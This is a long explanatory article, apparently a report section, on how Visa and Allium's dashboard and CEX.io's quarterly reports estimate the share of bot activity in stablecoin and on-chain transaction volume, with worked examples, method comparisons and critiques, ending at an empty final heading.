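# Measuring the share of bot activity in stablecoin and on-chain transaction volume

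## What on-chain volume counts and what "bot" can mean

Public blockchains are shared records of transfers that anyone can read. Much of the money that moves on them is in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar. Raw volume is the total value of all transfers recorded in a period, with none removed. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* cites reported figures of up to $35 trillion a year, while Batra, Zevin and colleagues (2026) count more than $62 trillion for 2025 in *Stablecoin Payments*, a Boston Consulting Group white paper.

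People send some of this money by hand, and programs send the rest. Since 2024, Visa and several data firms have tried to measure the programs' share and publish an adjusted volume that excludes it. Their filters differ, so an adjusted figure is hard to interpret without knowing who published it. The estimates matter for judging whether people use stablecoins to pay for things. They also describe the background activity that researchers would have to distinguish from AI-controlled wallets, which are addresses whose transfers an AI model decides.

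### Coins, accounts and exchanges

The two largest stablecoins are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, which together make up at least four-fifths of the market. Both are fiat-backed, which Visa defines as backed by reserves of ordinary currency held off the blockchain.

A coin sits at an address, which is an account on a blockchain. Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, has two kinds of account, described in the project's guide *Ethereum accounts*. The first is an externally owned account, and whoever has its private key, a long secret number, can send the coins. Opening one costs nothing, so one person may hold hundreds. The second is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. It has no key and runs its code only when a transaction reaches it.

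A centralised exchange, such as Binance or Coinbase, holds its customers' coins and records most trades on its own books. The blockchain shows mainly deposits, withdrawals and transfers between the exchange's own wallets. On a decentralised exchange (DEX), such as Uniswap, smart contracts handle the trading and every trade is public. Traders usually swap against a pool of coins at a price set by a formula, rather than directly with another person.

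MEV (maximal extractable value) bots have no close counterpart in ordinary finance. They are programs that profit from the order in which transactions enter a block, the batch in which a blockchain adds new entries. In the simplest case, a token has different prices on two DEXs, and the bot buys it on the cheaper one and sells it on the other within a single transaction. The Ethereum guide *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* gives an example in which such a trade turned 1,000 ether into 1,045. Other MEV bots buy just before another trader's large order and sell just after it, which leaves that trader with a worse price.

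A flash loan is a loan taken and repaid within a single transaction. The lending service Aave requires no collateral for these loans because the whole transaction, including the loan, is reversed if the borrower's contract cannot repay the money plus a fee, normally 0.05%.

### One transaction, several transfers

A transaction is one signed instruction to the blockchain. A transfer is one movement of a coin resulting from a transaction, and a single transaction can cause dozens of transfers. Raw volume is the sum of all transfers.

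*Nearly all stablecoin transactions are from bots and large-scale traders* (Nicolle, 2024) gives an example from Cuy Sheffield, Visa's head of crypto. Someone swaps $100 of USDC for PYUSD, PayPal's stablecoin, on Uniswap. The USDC going to the pool and the PYUSD coming back are separate transfers, so the blockchain records $200 of stablecoin volume, though the person still has $100. If the swap passes through a third stablecoin, the total rises by at least another $100.

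Flash loans let traders add much more to raw volume using money they don't own. A trader who borrows $10 million of USDC and returns it a moment later with a $5,000 fee adds a little over $20 million, not counting any trades made with the money.

Double counting is a measurement error that inflates the volume of trades by both people, such as someone swapping manually on Uniswap, and programs. A filter that corrects for it lowers the dollar total without removing any bots, so the gap between a raw and an adjusted figure does not measure bot activity.

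### Why the ledger cannot settle the matter

According to Batra and colleagues, an on-chain record contains the sending and receiving addresses, the coin and the blockchain, the amount, the time, and any smart contract involved. They give the example of a transfer of 180 USDT on BNB Smart Chain on the evening of 16 January 2025. The record of a card payment of the same size would also include the merchant's category and legal identity, the type of transaction and perhaps an invoice code. The USDT record doesn't show whether the sender was paying a supplier, topping up a spending account or moving their own savings between wallets. Analysts have to infer the purpose from patterns such as size, frequency, timing and the number of different counterparties.

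The record also doesn't show who or what decided to make a transaction. A valid signature proves that someone or something used the right key, and it looks the same whether a person tapped a phone, a script ran on a timer or an AI model chose the moment. The ledger shows whether an address is externally owned or a smart contract, but this distinction doesn't separate people from machines. Contracts only respond, so on Ethereum every chain of events starts from an externally owned address, and a bot needs one as much as a person does.

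Addresses also don't correspond one-to-one with actors. An exchange may serve thousands of customers from one address. Zheng, Lo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Solana Bots* that a bot is software running off the blockchain, visible only through the accounts it controls, and that it seldom corresponds to just one account. To study bots on Solana, a fast blockchain with low fees, they took 200 addresses from the public leaderboards of two bot services, so they knew in advance what controlled each one. In October 2025 the busiest of these addresses sent 6,742,370 transactions and the quietest sent five, too few for any rule that looks for heavy use to detect.

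Data firms label addresses according to who or what is probably behind them. The dashboard that Visa runs with the data firm Allium uses more than 3 million of these labels, which Visa describes as probabilistic.

### Four properties that headlines merge

Headlines such as Allium's *More Than 90% of Stablecoin Transactions Aren't Real, Study Finds* (2024) conflate four properties that a transfer can have independently of each other.

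A transfer is *automated* if a program sent it without a person approving that transfer. An automated transfer can serve any purpose, honest or dishonest. Visa uses *inorganic* for transfers it removes because they don't resemble ordinary use. These include bot transfers, but also deposits to and withdrawals from centralised exchanges, and issuers' creation and destruction of coins, any of which a person may have started by hand. A transfer is *not a payment* if nobody was paying anybody, whether for goods or services, in wages, or by sending money to a relative.

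Finally, it is *fake* if it belongs to a wash trade. *Wash Trades*, a guide from the American exchange operator CME Group, defines a wash trade as a fictitious trade that looks like a real purchase and sale. The parties do not intend to take a genuine market position or expose themselves to market risk. This definition depends on intent, which a blockchain does not record.

Four cases show how far these properties come apart.

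| Case | Automated? | Inorganic, for Visa? | Not a payment? | Fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A market maker's arbitrage program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A company's scheduled payroll | Yes | Not by category, but the filters can remove it | No, it is a payment | No |
| An exchange moving coins between its own wallets | Could be either | Yes | Yes | No |
| A person trading by hand with themselves | No | The filters can miss it | Yes | Yes |

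Most people picture an arbitrage program when they hear "bot". Sheffield (2024), in *Making sense of stablecoins*, calls arbitrage and market making vital to decentralised finance, and filters them out only because they do not resemble traditional settlement. Nick van Eck, a co-founder of the stablecoin company Agora, objected in DL News' *Visa says tens of billions of dollars of stablecoin transactions aren’t organic* that such a filter excludes trading firms, which are legitimate businesses. Austin Campbell of Columbia Business School gave the better answer in the same article, that the filter is suitable for measuring payments between people but not for measuring how much value the system settles. An opinion piece, Blockworks' *Stablecoins bots are a feature, not a bug*, defends the programs because they help blockchains run efficiently.

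An arbitrage that opens and closes within a single transaction takes no lasting position and runs almost no market risk, so it somewhat resembles a wash trade. Unlike a wash trade, though, it is made against pools that hold other people's money, at prices that really differ, and it brings those prices closer together.

Payroll, by contrast, is automated but still a payment, and Visa lists it as one. But Visa also drops any unlabelled address that sends more than 1,000 transactions or $10 million in 30 days. A company that pays 600 people twice a month sends 1,200 transactions, so its address would be dropped if it were unlabelled. If the company instead paid everyone in one transaction, Visa would count only the largest salary, because it counts only the largest stablecoin transfer in each transaction.

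DL News cites Tom Wan, an analyst at the investment firm 21Shares, who gave a $9 billion transfer of USDT on the Tron blockchain in 2021 as an example of an exchange moving coins internally. A staff member may have approved it, or a program may have sent it on schedule. Either way, nobody was paid or deceived, but the transfer adds as much to raw volume as 90 million payments of $100.

In the last case, a person sells a token from one of their wallets to another, perhaps to make the token look popular or to earn a reward for activity. This is the only one of the four cases that should be called "fake", but it involves no bot, because the person approves every trade. A couple of dozen such trades a month from unlabelled addresses would also fall well below Visa's limits.

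Fake trading is harder to detect than automated trading, and estimates of it depend heavily on the detection rule. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet in USDC. The paper warns that rapid buying and selling with little exposure does not prove wash trading, since lawful automated market makers do the same. Its method gives each wallet a score for how readily it closes its open positions, then repeatedly averages that score with those of its trading partners until the scores stabilize. Wallets that keep closing positions and trade mostly with others that do the same score near 1. Trades between high-scoring wallets count as likely wash trades. The method flags nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025.

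*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) applies a narrower rule to the same venue. It flags a trade only if one wallet is on both sides, or if two wallets reverse their trade in the same market within 128 blocks. The median suspect share across 600 markets was 0.97%. The two results do not contradict each other, because the narrow rule is a deliberate lower bound and a median across markets can differ from the share of all volume. Polymarket has blocked direct self-trades since April 2023, so the rule's first condition can flag few trades after that date.

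Suspected wash trading looks small in dollar terms compared with stablecoin volume. The analytics firm Chainalysis put it at up to $2.57 billion for 2024 on three blockchains, according to Economy Middle East's *Suspected wash trading on blockchains estimated at $2.57 billion in trading volume*. That is less than 0.01% of even McKinsey's $35 trillion figure for stablecoin volume. The two figures cover different assets, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude, but the wash trading estimate is far too small to support the claim that the transactions "aren't real".

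### Shares of what?

Even with "automated" clearly defined, bot activity can be measured as a share of dollar value, of the number of transfers or of the number of addresses, so any figure needs a stated unit. As a hypothetical example, a small blockchain has 1,000 active addresses in one month.

| | Programs | People | Programs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Transfers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
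| Average transfer | $100 | $2,100 | |
| Dollar value | $900,000 | $2,100,000 | 30% |

All three percentages are correct. If a person sends one more transfer of $6 million from an existing address, the programs' share of value falls from 30% to 10%. If a program sends it, their share rises to 77%. In both cases, the share of transfers stays at 90% and the share of addresses does not change. Mislabeling one large address could therefore change the measured share of value from 10% to 77%, or the reverse.

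Real transfers are uneven enough for this to matter. Mukhia, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws of Stablecoin Transactions*, analysed about 370 million USDT and USDC transfers on Ethereum from June 2024 to February 2026. Above some minimum size x_min, they found, the proportion of transfers at least as large as x follows a power law:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

Their estimates of α lie between about 1.4 and 1.8. At 1.5, transfers a hundred times as large are still a tenth as common, so they carry about ten times as many dollars in total. With α below 2, the formula has no finite average. In practice the supply of coins limits how large a transfer can be, but a few very large transfers still dominate any dollar total, while small transfers dominate any count.

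The same unevenness appears among known bots. Zheng and colleagues studied 200 Solana addresses, half from an arbitrage service and half from a trading service that customers run through the messaging app Telegram. The arbitrage addresses sent more than 99% of the 44 million transactions. Among those addresses, the average sent was 439,061 transactions in the month, while the median was 2,121.

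## The Visa and Allium dashboard

Visa launched its dashboard in April 2024 partly in response to a chart circulating on social media, which compared the yearly volume of stablecoins with that of Visa and two American bank payment systems, Fedwire and ACH. Stablecoins seemed to be catching up within about six years. To correct the comparison, Sheffield published a volume figure, calculated with Allium, that is meant to exclude trading programs. Others have since used the data, including the exchange CEX.io, which derives a quarterly bot share from it.

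### From raw to adjusted volume

The calculation starts with address labels, which largely determine whether a labelled address's transfers count. Visa excludes flows to and from exchanges, the creation and destruction of coins, and labelled infrastructure such as bots, MEV and bridges (services that move coins from one blockchain to another). Uniswap and Aave are also labelled, but a swap or a deposit there can still count.

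Allium's *Adjusted Volume Methodology* lists four sources for the labels: the company's own database, public tags, known contract deployments and the behaviour of addresses on the blockchain. Allium updates the labels weekly and reports a false-positive rate below 0.5%. But a few very large addresses account for much of the dollar total, so mislabelling one could cause a large error in that total even if the error rate across addresses is low. The rate also excludes bots that have no label. Outsiders can't check the labels or the reported rate because Allium keeps the labels private.

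Unlabelled addresses go through two filters. The single-direction filter corrects for double counting by keeping only the largest stablecoin transfer in each transaction, so a $100 swap of USDC for PYUSD counts as $100 instead of $200. It works less well for flash loans, because a $10 million loan still adds just over $10 million to the measured volume, though the trader never owned the money.

Allium's *Stablecoin Volume Metrics* describes an alternative that would fix this. The method subtracts what each address sent from what it received and counts only the largest net receipt. For the loan, that is the lender's $5,000 fee, ignoring any trades made with the borrowed money. Visa uses the simpler version, so it relies on its other filter and its labels to catch flash loans.

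The other filter is the activity threshold of 1,000 transactions or $10 million in 30 days. A thousand transactions is one every 43 minutes, day and night, which few people could keep up by hand. The dollar limit is a much weaker test of automation, because a person can exceed it with a single $12 million transfer, while a program that makes small payments can stay far below it.

Under Visa's current wording, the filter removes any address that exceeds either limit. Sheffield's original wording, quoted in The Daily Hodl (2024), likewise keeps only addresses below both limits. Allium's documentation gives the example of an address with more than 1,000 transactions *and* $10 million in volume, which, read literally, means that only addresses exceeding both limits are removed. A firm that sends 1,200 salaries worth $3 million in total would therefore be removed under Visa's wording but kept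 under Allium's.

### Five invented addresses

Suppose five addresses are active over the same 30 days. A saver moves $40,000 to a new wallet by hand, in four transfers. A payroll firm's program pays 600 people $2,500 each, twice. An exchange sends customer withdrawals from a hot wallet, which it keeps online for everyday transfers. An arbitrage bot repeatedly sends $5,000 of USDC to one pool and gets slightly more back from another. A slower bot buys $8,000 of ether on Uniswap 20 times a day. Only the exchange's address has a label.

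| Address | Transactions | Raw volume | Visa's adjusted volume | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 4 | $0.04 million | $0.04 million | Below both limits |
| Payroll firm | 1,200 | $3 million | $0 | More than 1,000 transactions |
| Exchange hot wallet | 50,000 | $200 million | $0 | Exchange label |
| Arbitrage bot | 20,000 | $200 million | $0 | Over both limits |
| Slow bot | 600 | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | Below both limits |
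| Total | 71,804 | $407.84 million | $4.84 million | |

Visa's method keeps 1.2% of the raw volume. The other 98.8% is not the bots' share, because it includes about $100 million from double counting the arbitrage bot's trades and another $200 million that customers asked the exchange to send them. The method also misses the slow bot, which sent 99% of the adjusted volume, the part that is supposed to be organic.

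The method misclassifies the slow bot whether the aim is to measure payments or to exclude automation. It misclassifies the payroll firm only if the aim is to measure payments, since the firm's transfers are automated. The exchange is harder to judge because a program signs each withdrawal but a customer requests it.

Allium also has its own, stricter rule for measuring payments. It excludes every transfer in which either side is an exchange, infrastructure or a decentralised finance (DeFi) service, which offers trading or lending through smart contracts. Its published filter has no activity threshold. This rule removes the slow bot, because Uniswap is on the other side of its trades, and keeps the payroll firm. The total for the five addresses is $3.04 million, compared with $4.84 million under Visa's rule, and only the saver's $40,000 is in both totals.

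The stricter rule would miss a bot that trades only with unlabelled addresses, however active it was. The rule's documentation lists withdrawals from exchanges to personal wallets as retained, but a worked example excludes them.

### Sorting transfers by use

Visa also gives each transfer a use category. The main split is between payments and everything else. The non-payment categories include DeFi, exchange flows, investment and trading, store of value (coins that a wallet accumulates and holds), and short-term routing (money that passes through an address or returns within a short time). Visa labels very small transfers as dust and leaves transfers that fit no other category, including gambling, unclassified.

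Visa doesn't publish the detailed rules behind these categories, but Allium's *Payments Pipeline Overview* documents a similar classification. It first types each wallet as consumer, business or institutional, using its balance, 30-day volume, average transfer size, rhythm of activity and any labels. It then checks each transfer against a list of rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match:

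1. Large transfers between businesses, wallets with very high average transfers, and quick round trips count as investment or trading.
2. An inflow that is large for the receiver and mostly stays where it is counts as store of value.
3. A payment-sized transfer that involves a consumer or a business counts as a payment.
4. Anything else stays unclassified.

None of these rules tests whether a person or a program sent the money. A script that pays $50 to an unlabelled address 30 times a day sends 900 transactions a month and stays below both of Visa's limits. These transactions would probably count as payments, and may well be payments, even though they are automated.

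Allium classes a wallet as a business only if it holds a real working balance. It counts wallets that move large sums but hold almost nothing as consumers, to avoid inflating the total for payments between businesses. Its examples of such wallets are routing and pass-through addresses, which are more likely to belong to programs than to people. Allium advertises on its website that 83% of classified stablecoin volume comes from consumer wallets. An unknown part of that 83% may come from these addresses, so the figure is poor evidence that people are behind the volume.

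The dashboard also has a narrower measure, retail-sized transfers, which includes only the transfers in adjusted volume that are below $250. Visa chose that limit because 95% of the retail transactions it identified were no larger. *Mapping Retail Stablecoin Activity Through Visa's $45 Lens*, a Crossing the Midcurve post by someone at Allium who worked on the dashboard, put these transfers at 0.6% of adjusted dollar volume but about 40% of adjusted transactions.

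Visa's *Stablecoins* counts 1.3 billion retail-sized transactions in 2025, more than half of the adjusted number, and calls the adjusted transactions "user-initiated". The method doesn't fully support that description, because its filters remove highly active addresses and some labelled ones, but a script that sends small amounts infrequently can pass both. Programs could make up a considerable share of the 1.3 billion.

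### Three versions

Visa has changed its method at least twice since the launch, and the treatment of exchanges changed each time.

The April 2024 version consisted of the two filters, which Sheffield called a simple heuristic. The threshold applied to any address, so it excluded an exchange's hot wallet because of its high activity. The total still included deposits from customers who stayed below the limits.

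Visa replaced this version in September 2024. In a foreword to *Stablecoins* (2024), from the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, Sheffield announced a refined method with filters that Visa had agreed with Castle Island, Allium and the data firm Artemis. Allium (2024) says it created the method jointly with Visa, and Binance (2024) calls the release V2. Allium's documentation describes a filter of this kind, which uses labels to remove transfers between two exchange addresses. Customer deposits and withdrawals now counted towards adjusted volume, and Visa put exchanges at 41% of that volume from January to August 2024.

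This change raised the totals considerably. crypto.news' *Survey* reports that the Castle Island study had stablecoins on course for $5.28 trillion in volume in 2024, or $440 billion a month. The April version had shown $265 billion for 30 days. If exchanges made up 41% of the new monthly figure, about $260 billion came from elsewhere, which is close to the April total. The match is partly luck, since the April version already included many deposits, but it suggests that most of the increase came from counting exchange flows rather than from heavier use. Visa evidently recalculated earlier months this time, because its 41% covers months before the new version existed.

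The version on Visa's page in 2026 again excludes exchange flows, this time based on their label rather than how active the address is. Visa's *Stablecoins and the future of onchain finance* (2025), a white paper for banks, had put deposits and withdrawals at 36% of adjusted volume in 2025. A copy of the dashboard page saved on 10 March 2026 has the new rule, so Visa made the change between the white paper and that date. Visa doesn't say on the page exactly when it made the change or whether it recalculated earlier months, and the published totals are conflicting evidence on the recalculation.

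Solana Compass' *Visa Onchain Analytics Reports Record $1.79 Trillion in Adjusted Stablecoin Volume* (2026) reports that adjusted volume in June 2026 was 125% higher than in June 2025, which implies about $800 billion for June 2025. In July 2025, Sheffield published $817.5 billion for a 30-day period. If Visa had since removed 36% of the volume from older months, the June 2025 figure would now be closer to $520 billion. This suggests that Visa did not revise the older figures.

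The same article's 12-month total, $10.2 trillion for the year to about June 2026, suggests the opposite. February, May and June 2026 account for about $4.7 trillion, leaving an average of roughly $610 billion for each of the other nine months. Yet Visa's *How financial institutions can create better value propositions for customers* (2026) had calendar 2025 on track to exceed $10 trillion, an average of more than $830 billion a month. Either Visa has lowered some of the earlier figures or the article's total is wrong. Until Visa explains what it did, growth rates that span the change are unreliable.

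### What moved the totals

| Period | Raw volume | Visa's adjusted volume | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days to 24 April 2024 | $2.65 trillion | $265 billion | 10% |
| April 2024 | $2.2 trillion | $149 billion | 7% |
| 12 months, published in 2025 | $33 trillion | $6.4 trillion | 19% |
| 30 days, published in July 2025 | $3.9 trillion | $817.5 billion | 21% |
| June 2026 | – | $1.79 trillion | – |
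| 30 days, reported in September 2026 | $4.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 24% |

The two adjusted volume figures from spring 2024 are hard to reconcile. Sheffield published $265 billion, and Nicolle reported the $149 billion that led to headlines about more than 90% of volume. The two periods share 24 days. Even if nobody had moved any coins in the last six days of April, adjusted volume would have had to average $19 billion a day in the last six days of March to reach $265 billion. The average for April was $5 billion. The same calculation for raw volume requires only $75 billion a day in late March, close to the April average of $73 billion.

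A nearly fourfold drop in organic activity within a week is hard to believe, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. DL News reported just over $8 billion of adjusted volume on 30 April, out of more than $75 billion. That is about 11%, much closer to Sheffield's 10% than to the 7% the headlines were based on.

The share of raw volume left after filtering rose from 19% in the white paper to 24% in the latest 30-day figures, which Rolfe reported in *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* in September 2026. It rose even though Visa had stopped counting exchange flows, which should have lowered it. Removing 36% from the white paper's $6.4 trillion to adjust for that change leaves about $4.1 trillion, or 12% of raw volume, so the share doubled on a roughly comparable basis.

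This could reflect more use by people and companies. It could also reflect new labels, because a busy address that Allium identifies as a legitimate business may no longer have to pass the threshold. Or more automated volume may now get through the filters.

The record volume in June 2026 is a reason to take the third possibility seriously. According to Solana Compass, adjusted volume rose by 63% in one month to $1.79 trillion, just above February's $1.78 trillion. USDC made up 67% of it, and Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, carried $565 billion, more than any other chain. In 2025, the Crossing the Midcurve post reported that USDT made up about 65% of adjusted volume. By September 2026, the 30-day figure had fallen back to $1.1 trillion, about the same as in May.

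Visa's page had stated the current rule since at least March, so a rule change is unlikely to explain the jump and the fall. More likely, some users changed their behaviour or Allium changed its labels. Wages, remittances and shopping don't normally rise by 63% in a month and then fall back, but a few large traders or programs can easily cause such a swing.

Payments have grown more slowly than adjusted volume. Whale Alert's *Stablecoin payments rise 45% to $482 billion* (2026) reports an Allium figure of $482 billion in stablecoin payments through September 2026, up 45% on a year earlier. June's adjusted volume was up 125%. The gap is probably smaller over a full year because June was a peak month, but it supports Rolfe's advice not to mistake adjusted volume for payments.

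Some of the adjusted volume follows the working week. Visa's white paper gives an average of $24.2 billion on weekdays and $13.7 billion on weekend days. Visa suggests that the difference may come from institutions that work only on weekdays. This pattern doesn't show how much of the volume people sent by hand, because trading programs also do less when markets are quiet.

### How much of the removed volume is bots

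Allium's own website has the best evidence against reading the removed share as a bot share. There, the company breaks down a much larger total of $176 trillion in reported volume, of which it keeps $17 trillion. It doesn't state what period these figures cover.

| Removed by Allium | Amount | Share of the $176 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Movements within one organisation | $100 trillion | 57% |
| Routing through DEXs and bridges | $43 trillion | 24% |
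| Bots and high-frequency trading | $9 trillion | 5% |
| Internal steps of smart contracts | $4 trillion | 2% |
| Wash trading and spam | $3 trillion | 2% |

Allium removes 90% of the volume but attributes only 5% of it to bots and high-frequency trading. The 5% is best read as a rough minimum for the automated share, because Allium categorizes transfers by purpose and automated transfers can appear in any category. For example, programs probably send much of what an exchange moves between its own wallets, and most routing runs through smart contracts that programs call. The true automated share could be far higher, but it can't be calculated from these figures.

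The last row also complicates the comparison in the previous section, because Allium's $3 trillion is more than a thousand times Chainalysis's $2.57 billion estimate of suspected wash trading. The two figures don't directly conflict, since Allium's includes spam and probably covers a longer period and many more blockchains. But even Allium's figure is less than 2% of the volume, so fake trading still explains very little of the gap between raw and adjusted volume.

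### The critics

Most critics in 2024 objected to what the filters leave out. CoinDesk's *What Visa's 'Organic' Stablecoin Report Misses* (2024) argued that the method omits some key uses of stablecoins, including trading. *Stablecoins Are Growing, And The Visa Report Proves It*, a Forbes article by Stein Smith that Allium reposted on its site, raised an objection much like van Eck's, that the method removes institutions and high-frequency traders, which are among the most active users.

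Visa answered in Sheffield's launch post that such transactions are hard to compare with payments that a consumer or business likely started. The Allium author's post adds the analogy of a $5 coffee bought by card, where the money passes through two banks, a card network and processors. A blockchain that recorded every step would show a total of several times $5, but only the $5 payment is of interest.

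The analogy is a good argument for the single-direction filter and for removing routing, but not for the dollar limit. A fund that buys $20 million of tokens has made one large purchase, so leaving it out corrects no double counting. Visa can reasonably exclude it from an estimate of everyday payments, but doing so doesn't help determine whether a program was involved. The critics are right about the limit, which also makes the adjusted figure a worse guide to automation.

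Stein Smith also reports a more specific objection from Austin Campbell. Some exchanges hold stablecoins to back prepaid cards, some of which Visa issues. The threshold may have removed these exchanges' wallets, along with transfers that support purchases in shops. The 2026 rule would also exclude these transfers if the wallets are labeled as exchanges. As stablecoin cards spread, Visa could classify a growing share of real spending as inorganic.

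Ledger Insights pointed out that the dashboard misses trades that never reach a blockchain. Most crypto trading happens on exchanges' own books and is usually settled in USDT, so the dashboard undercounts the use of USDT and, Ledger Insights argued, makes USDC look more important than it probably is. Visa has never claimed to measure more than on-chain transfers, so this is a limit on the dashboard's coverage rather than a mistake in its filters. The adjustment reduced the imbalance in 2025, when USDT made up about 40% of raw volume but about 65% of adjusted volume.

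Coverage also affects the percentages. In July 2025, Sheffield listed six dollar coins on eleven blockchains. Batra and colleagues report a raw total of more than $62 trillion for 2025, nearly twice the white paper's $33 trillion for 12 months. The periods differ, but a bot share calculated from one total can't be applied to the other.

Ledger Insights and Nicolle also brought up Visa's commercial interest. Visa handled more than $12 trillion of transactions in the year before the launch and could lose business if stablecoins became a common way to pay, so a low estimate of real stablecoin use would suit it. But Visa also sells stablecoin advice to banks and works with companies that issue stablecoin cards. Solana Compass reports that Visa's own settlement in USDC had reached an annual rate of $7 billion by April 2026. A high estimate would help that business, so Visa's interests don't clearly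 favor either a low or a high estimate.

Sheffield invited readers at the launch to suggest better methods, and Visa shows the raw totals next to the adjusted ones. Anyone with blockchain data can recompute the two filters and test different limits. However, outsiders cannot reproduce the labels, and because the 2026 version relies on them to remove exchange flows, they now affect the result more than the published limits suggest.

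## CEX.io's quarterly bot share

The exchange CEX.io calculates the share of stablecoin volume that comes from bots, and many headlines about stablecoin bots are based on its reports. Visa's dashboard gives only a raw total and an adjusted total. *Stablecoin Landscape* (Otychenko, 2025), CEX.io's review of 2024, attributed 70% of that year's stablecoin volume to bots. CEX.io's figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 76%.

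### How CEX.io reaches 70%

Otychenko, CEX.io's lead analyst, used several data providers, including Artemis and the Visa and Allium dashboard. crypto.news' *Bots accounted for 70% of stablecoin transaction volume in 2024, survey reveals* credits Allium for the transaction data. CEX.io starts from raw volume, $27.6 trillion in 2024, and subtracts the adjusted volume, which it also calls organic. The difference is the volume removed by the adjustment, and it averaged 77% of the total in 2024. CEX.io calls this removed volume "unadjusted", which is confusing because other publishers use that word for the raw total.

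CEX.io then takes out two kinds of transfer that it doesn't consider bot activity: internal steps of smart contracts and movements within an exchange. It attributes everything left to bots, which in 2024 came to 90% of the removed volume:

bot share = 0.77 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

CEX.io rounds this to 70%. The report also mentions 80%, which is the equivalent of the 90% for 2023, not the lower end of a range.

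Otychenko adds that bot activity quadrupled from 2023 to 2024, while adjusted volume doubled. These rounded figures imply a raw volume of about $9 trillion for 2023, a little over half of it from bots. The bot share therefore rose much more between 2023 and 2024 than it has since.

Volume in the third quarter of 2025 can be split in the same way. *Stablecoin Volumes Reached Record Highs In Q3* (Manning, 2025) quotes CEX.io's bot share of 71%. *Stablecoin supply swelled by a record $45bn in three months* (ForkLog, 2025) gives a raw volume of $15.6 trillion and an organic volume of "$2.9bn", evidently a mistake for $2.9 trillion. The volume that is neither bot nor organic must be internal transfers.

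| | 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organic | $6.3 trillion (23%) | $2.9 trillion (19%) |
| Internal to contracts or exchanges | $2.1 trillion (8%) | $1.6 trillion (10%) |
| Attributed to bots | $19.1 trillion (69%) | $11.1 trillion (71%) |

CEX.io describes the 71% as a share of "transactions", but the series measures dollar value.

### Who is in the remainder

CEX.io counts volume as bot activity if it comes from an address that Allium has labelled as a bot, or from an unlabelled address that exceeded the activity threshold of 1,000 transactions or $10 million in 30 days. CEX.io acknowledges the second group when it writes of "bot activity and unlabeled high-frequency transfers", but its headline figure combines both groups.

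The unlabelled group is probably much larger than the labelled one. In Allium's breakdown of $176 trillion, bots and high-frequency trading account for 5%. If the same proportion held in the third quarter of 2025, labelled bots would make up about 5 of CEX.io's 71 percentage points, and unlabelled addresses the other 66. This estimate is rough because Allium's total covers a different period and probably more coins and blockchains. But even if the labelled share were seven times as large, it would make up only about half of the 71%.

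The two breakdowns also differ on internal movements, which make up 57% of Allium's total and about 10% of CEX.io's. This may be partly because CEX.io counts only movements within exchanges as internal, while Allium counts movements within any organisation. A trading firm's transfers between its own unlabelled wallets could then count as internal for Allium and as bot activity for CEX.io.

The 71% is the share of volume from addresses that are labelled as bots or exceed a transaction or dollar limit. Many of the unlabelled addresses are surely bots, especially those with thousands of transactions a month. But the dollar limit also catches funds, payment companies and wealthy individuals, and CEX.io doesn't publish how much volume each limit removes. The figure misses some automation too, because bots that stay under the limits are counted as organic and programs make many of the internal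 transfers that CEX.io sets aside. So the true automated share could be higher or lower than 71%.

Some news coverage makes the opposite mistake and treats all non-bot volume as retail. crypto.news' *Retail stablecoin use climbs to ATH, but bots still dominate* states that retail transfers were 30% of the quarter's volume. The same article gives a forecast of just over $60 billion in retail transfers for all of 2025, which is only 0.4% of that one quarter's $15.6 trillion. The 30% is the share left after subtracting bot volume, and nearly all of it consists of larger transfers.

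### The series since 2024

Stablecoin Insider's *Q1 2026 Stablecoin Report* (2026) contains the two latest figures in the table. The raw volume for the fourth quarter of 2025 is calculated from the 51% growth the report gives for the next quarter.

| Period | Raw volume | Bot share | Implied bot volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $27.6 trillion | 70% | $19 trillion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | – | 68% | – |
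| Third quarter of 2025 | $15.6 trillion | 71% | $11 trillion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $18.5 trillion | 70% | $13 trillion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $28 trillion | 76% | $21 trillion |

Stablecoin Insider also reports $21.5 trillion of "adjusted real transfers" for the first quarter of 2026. That is close to 76% of $28 trillion, so the site has probably mislabeled the bot volume. A reader who trusted the label would conclude that about three-quarters of the volume was genuine.

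The bot share hardly changed until the end of 2025, although raw volume grew from an average of $6.9 trillion a quarter in 2024 to nearly three times that in the last quarter of 2025. Bot and non-bot volume evidently grew at about the same pace. A change of two or three percentage points between quarters means little, since relabelling a few large addresses could produce it.

The rise to 76% is larger and has two plausible explanations. One is that trading programs actually became more active. Dune, a blockchain data firm, found that monthly USDC transfer volume on Base doubled in January 2026, and suggested a spike in DEX and arbitrage activity as a possible cause.

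The other is Visa's rule change. In CEX.io's 2024 report, adjusted volume included transfers to centralised exchanges. By March 2026 Visa had dropped these flows, which had made up 36% of its adjusted volume in 2025. Organic volume was about 19% of CEX.io's total in the third quarter of 2025, so dropping exchange flows would lower that share by about 7 percentage points. If CEX.io used the new data and left those flows in its remainder, the bot share would have risen by about as much as it did, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

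The mix of coins also fits a rule that excludes exchange flows. According to Stablecoin Insider, USDC made up roughly 80% of organic volume in the first quarter of 2026, overtaking USDT. USDT had been well ahead in Visa's adjusted volume in 2025, and it would lose the most from such a rule because it is the main coin for trading on exchanges. But USDC's organic volume also grew by 59% in the quarter, and removing transfers can't make a total grow. The rule and real growth in USDC volume probably both contributed, and the 76% can't be safely compared with the earlier figures until CEX.io states how it treated the change.

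CEX.io's percentages also apply only to its own volume totals. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Transactions Rose to Record $33 Trillion in 2025* (2026) cites Artemis's figure of $33 trillion in raw volume for the whole year. In CEX.io's series, the last two quarters of 2025 alone total about $34 trillion.

### Differences between coins

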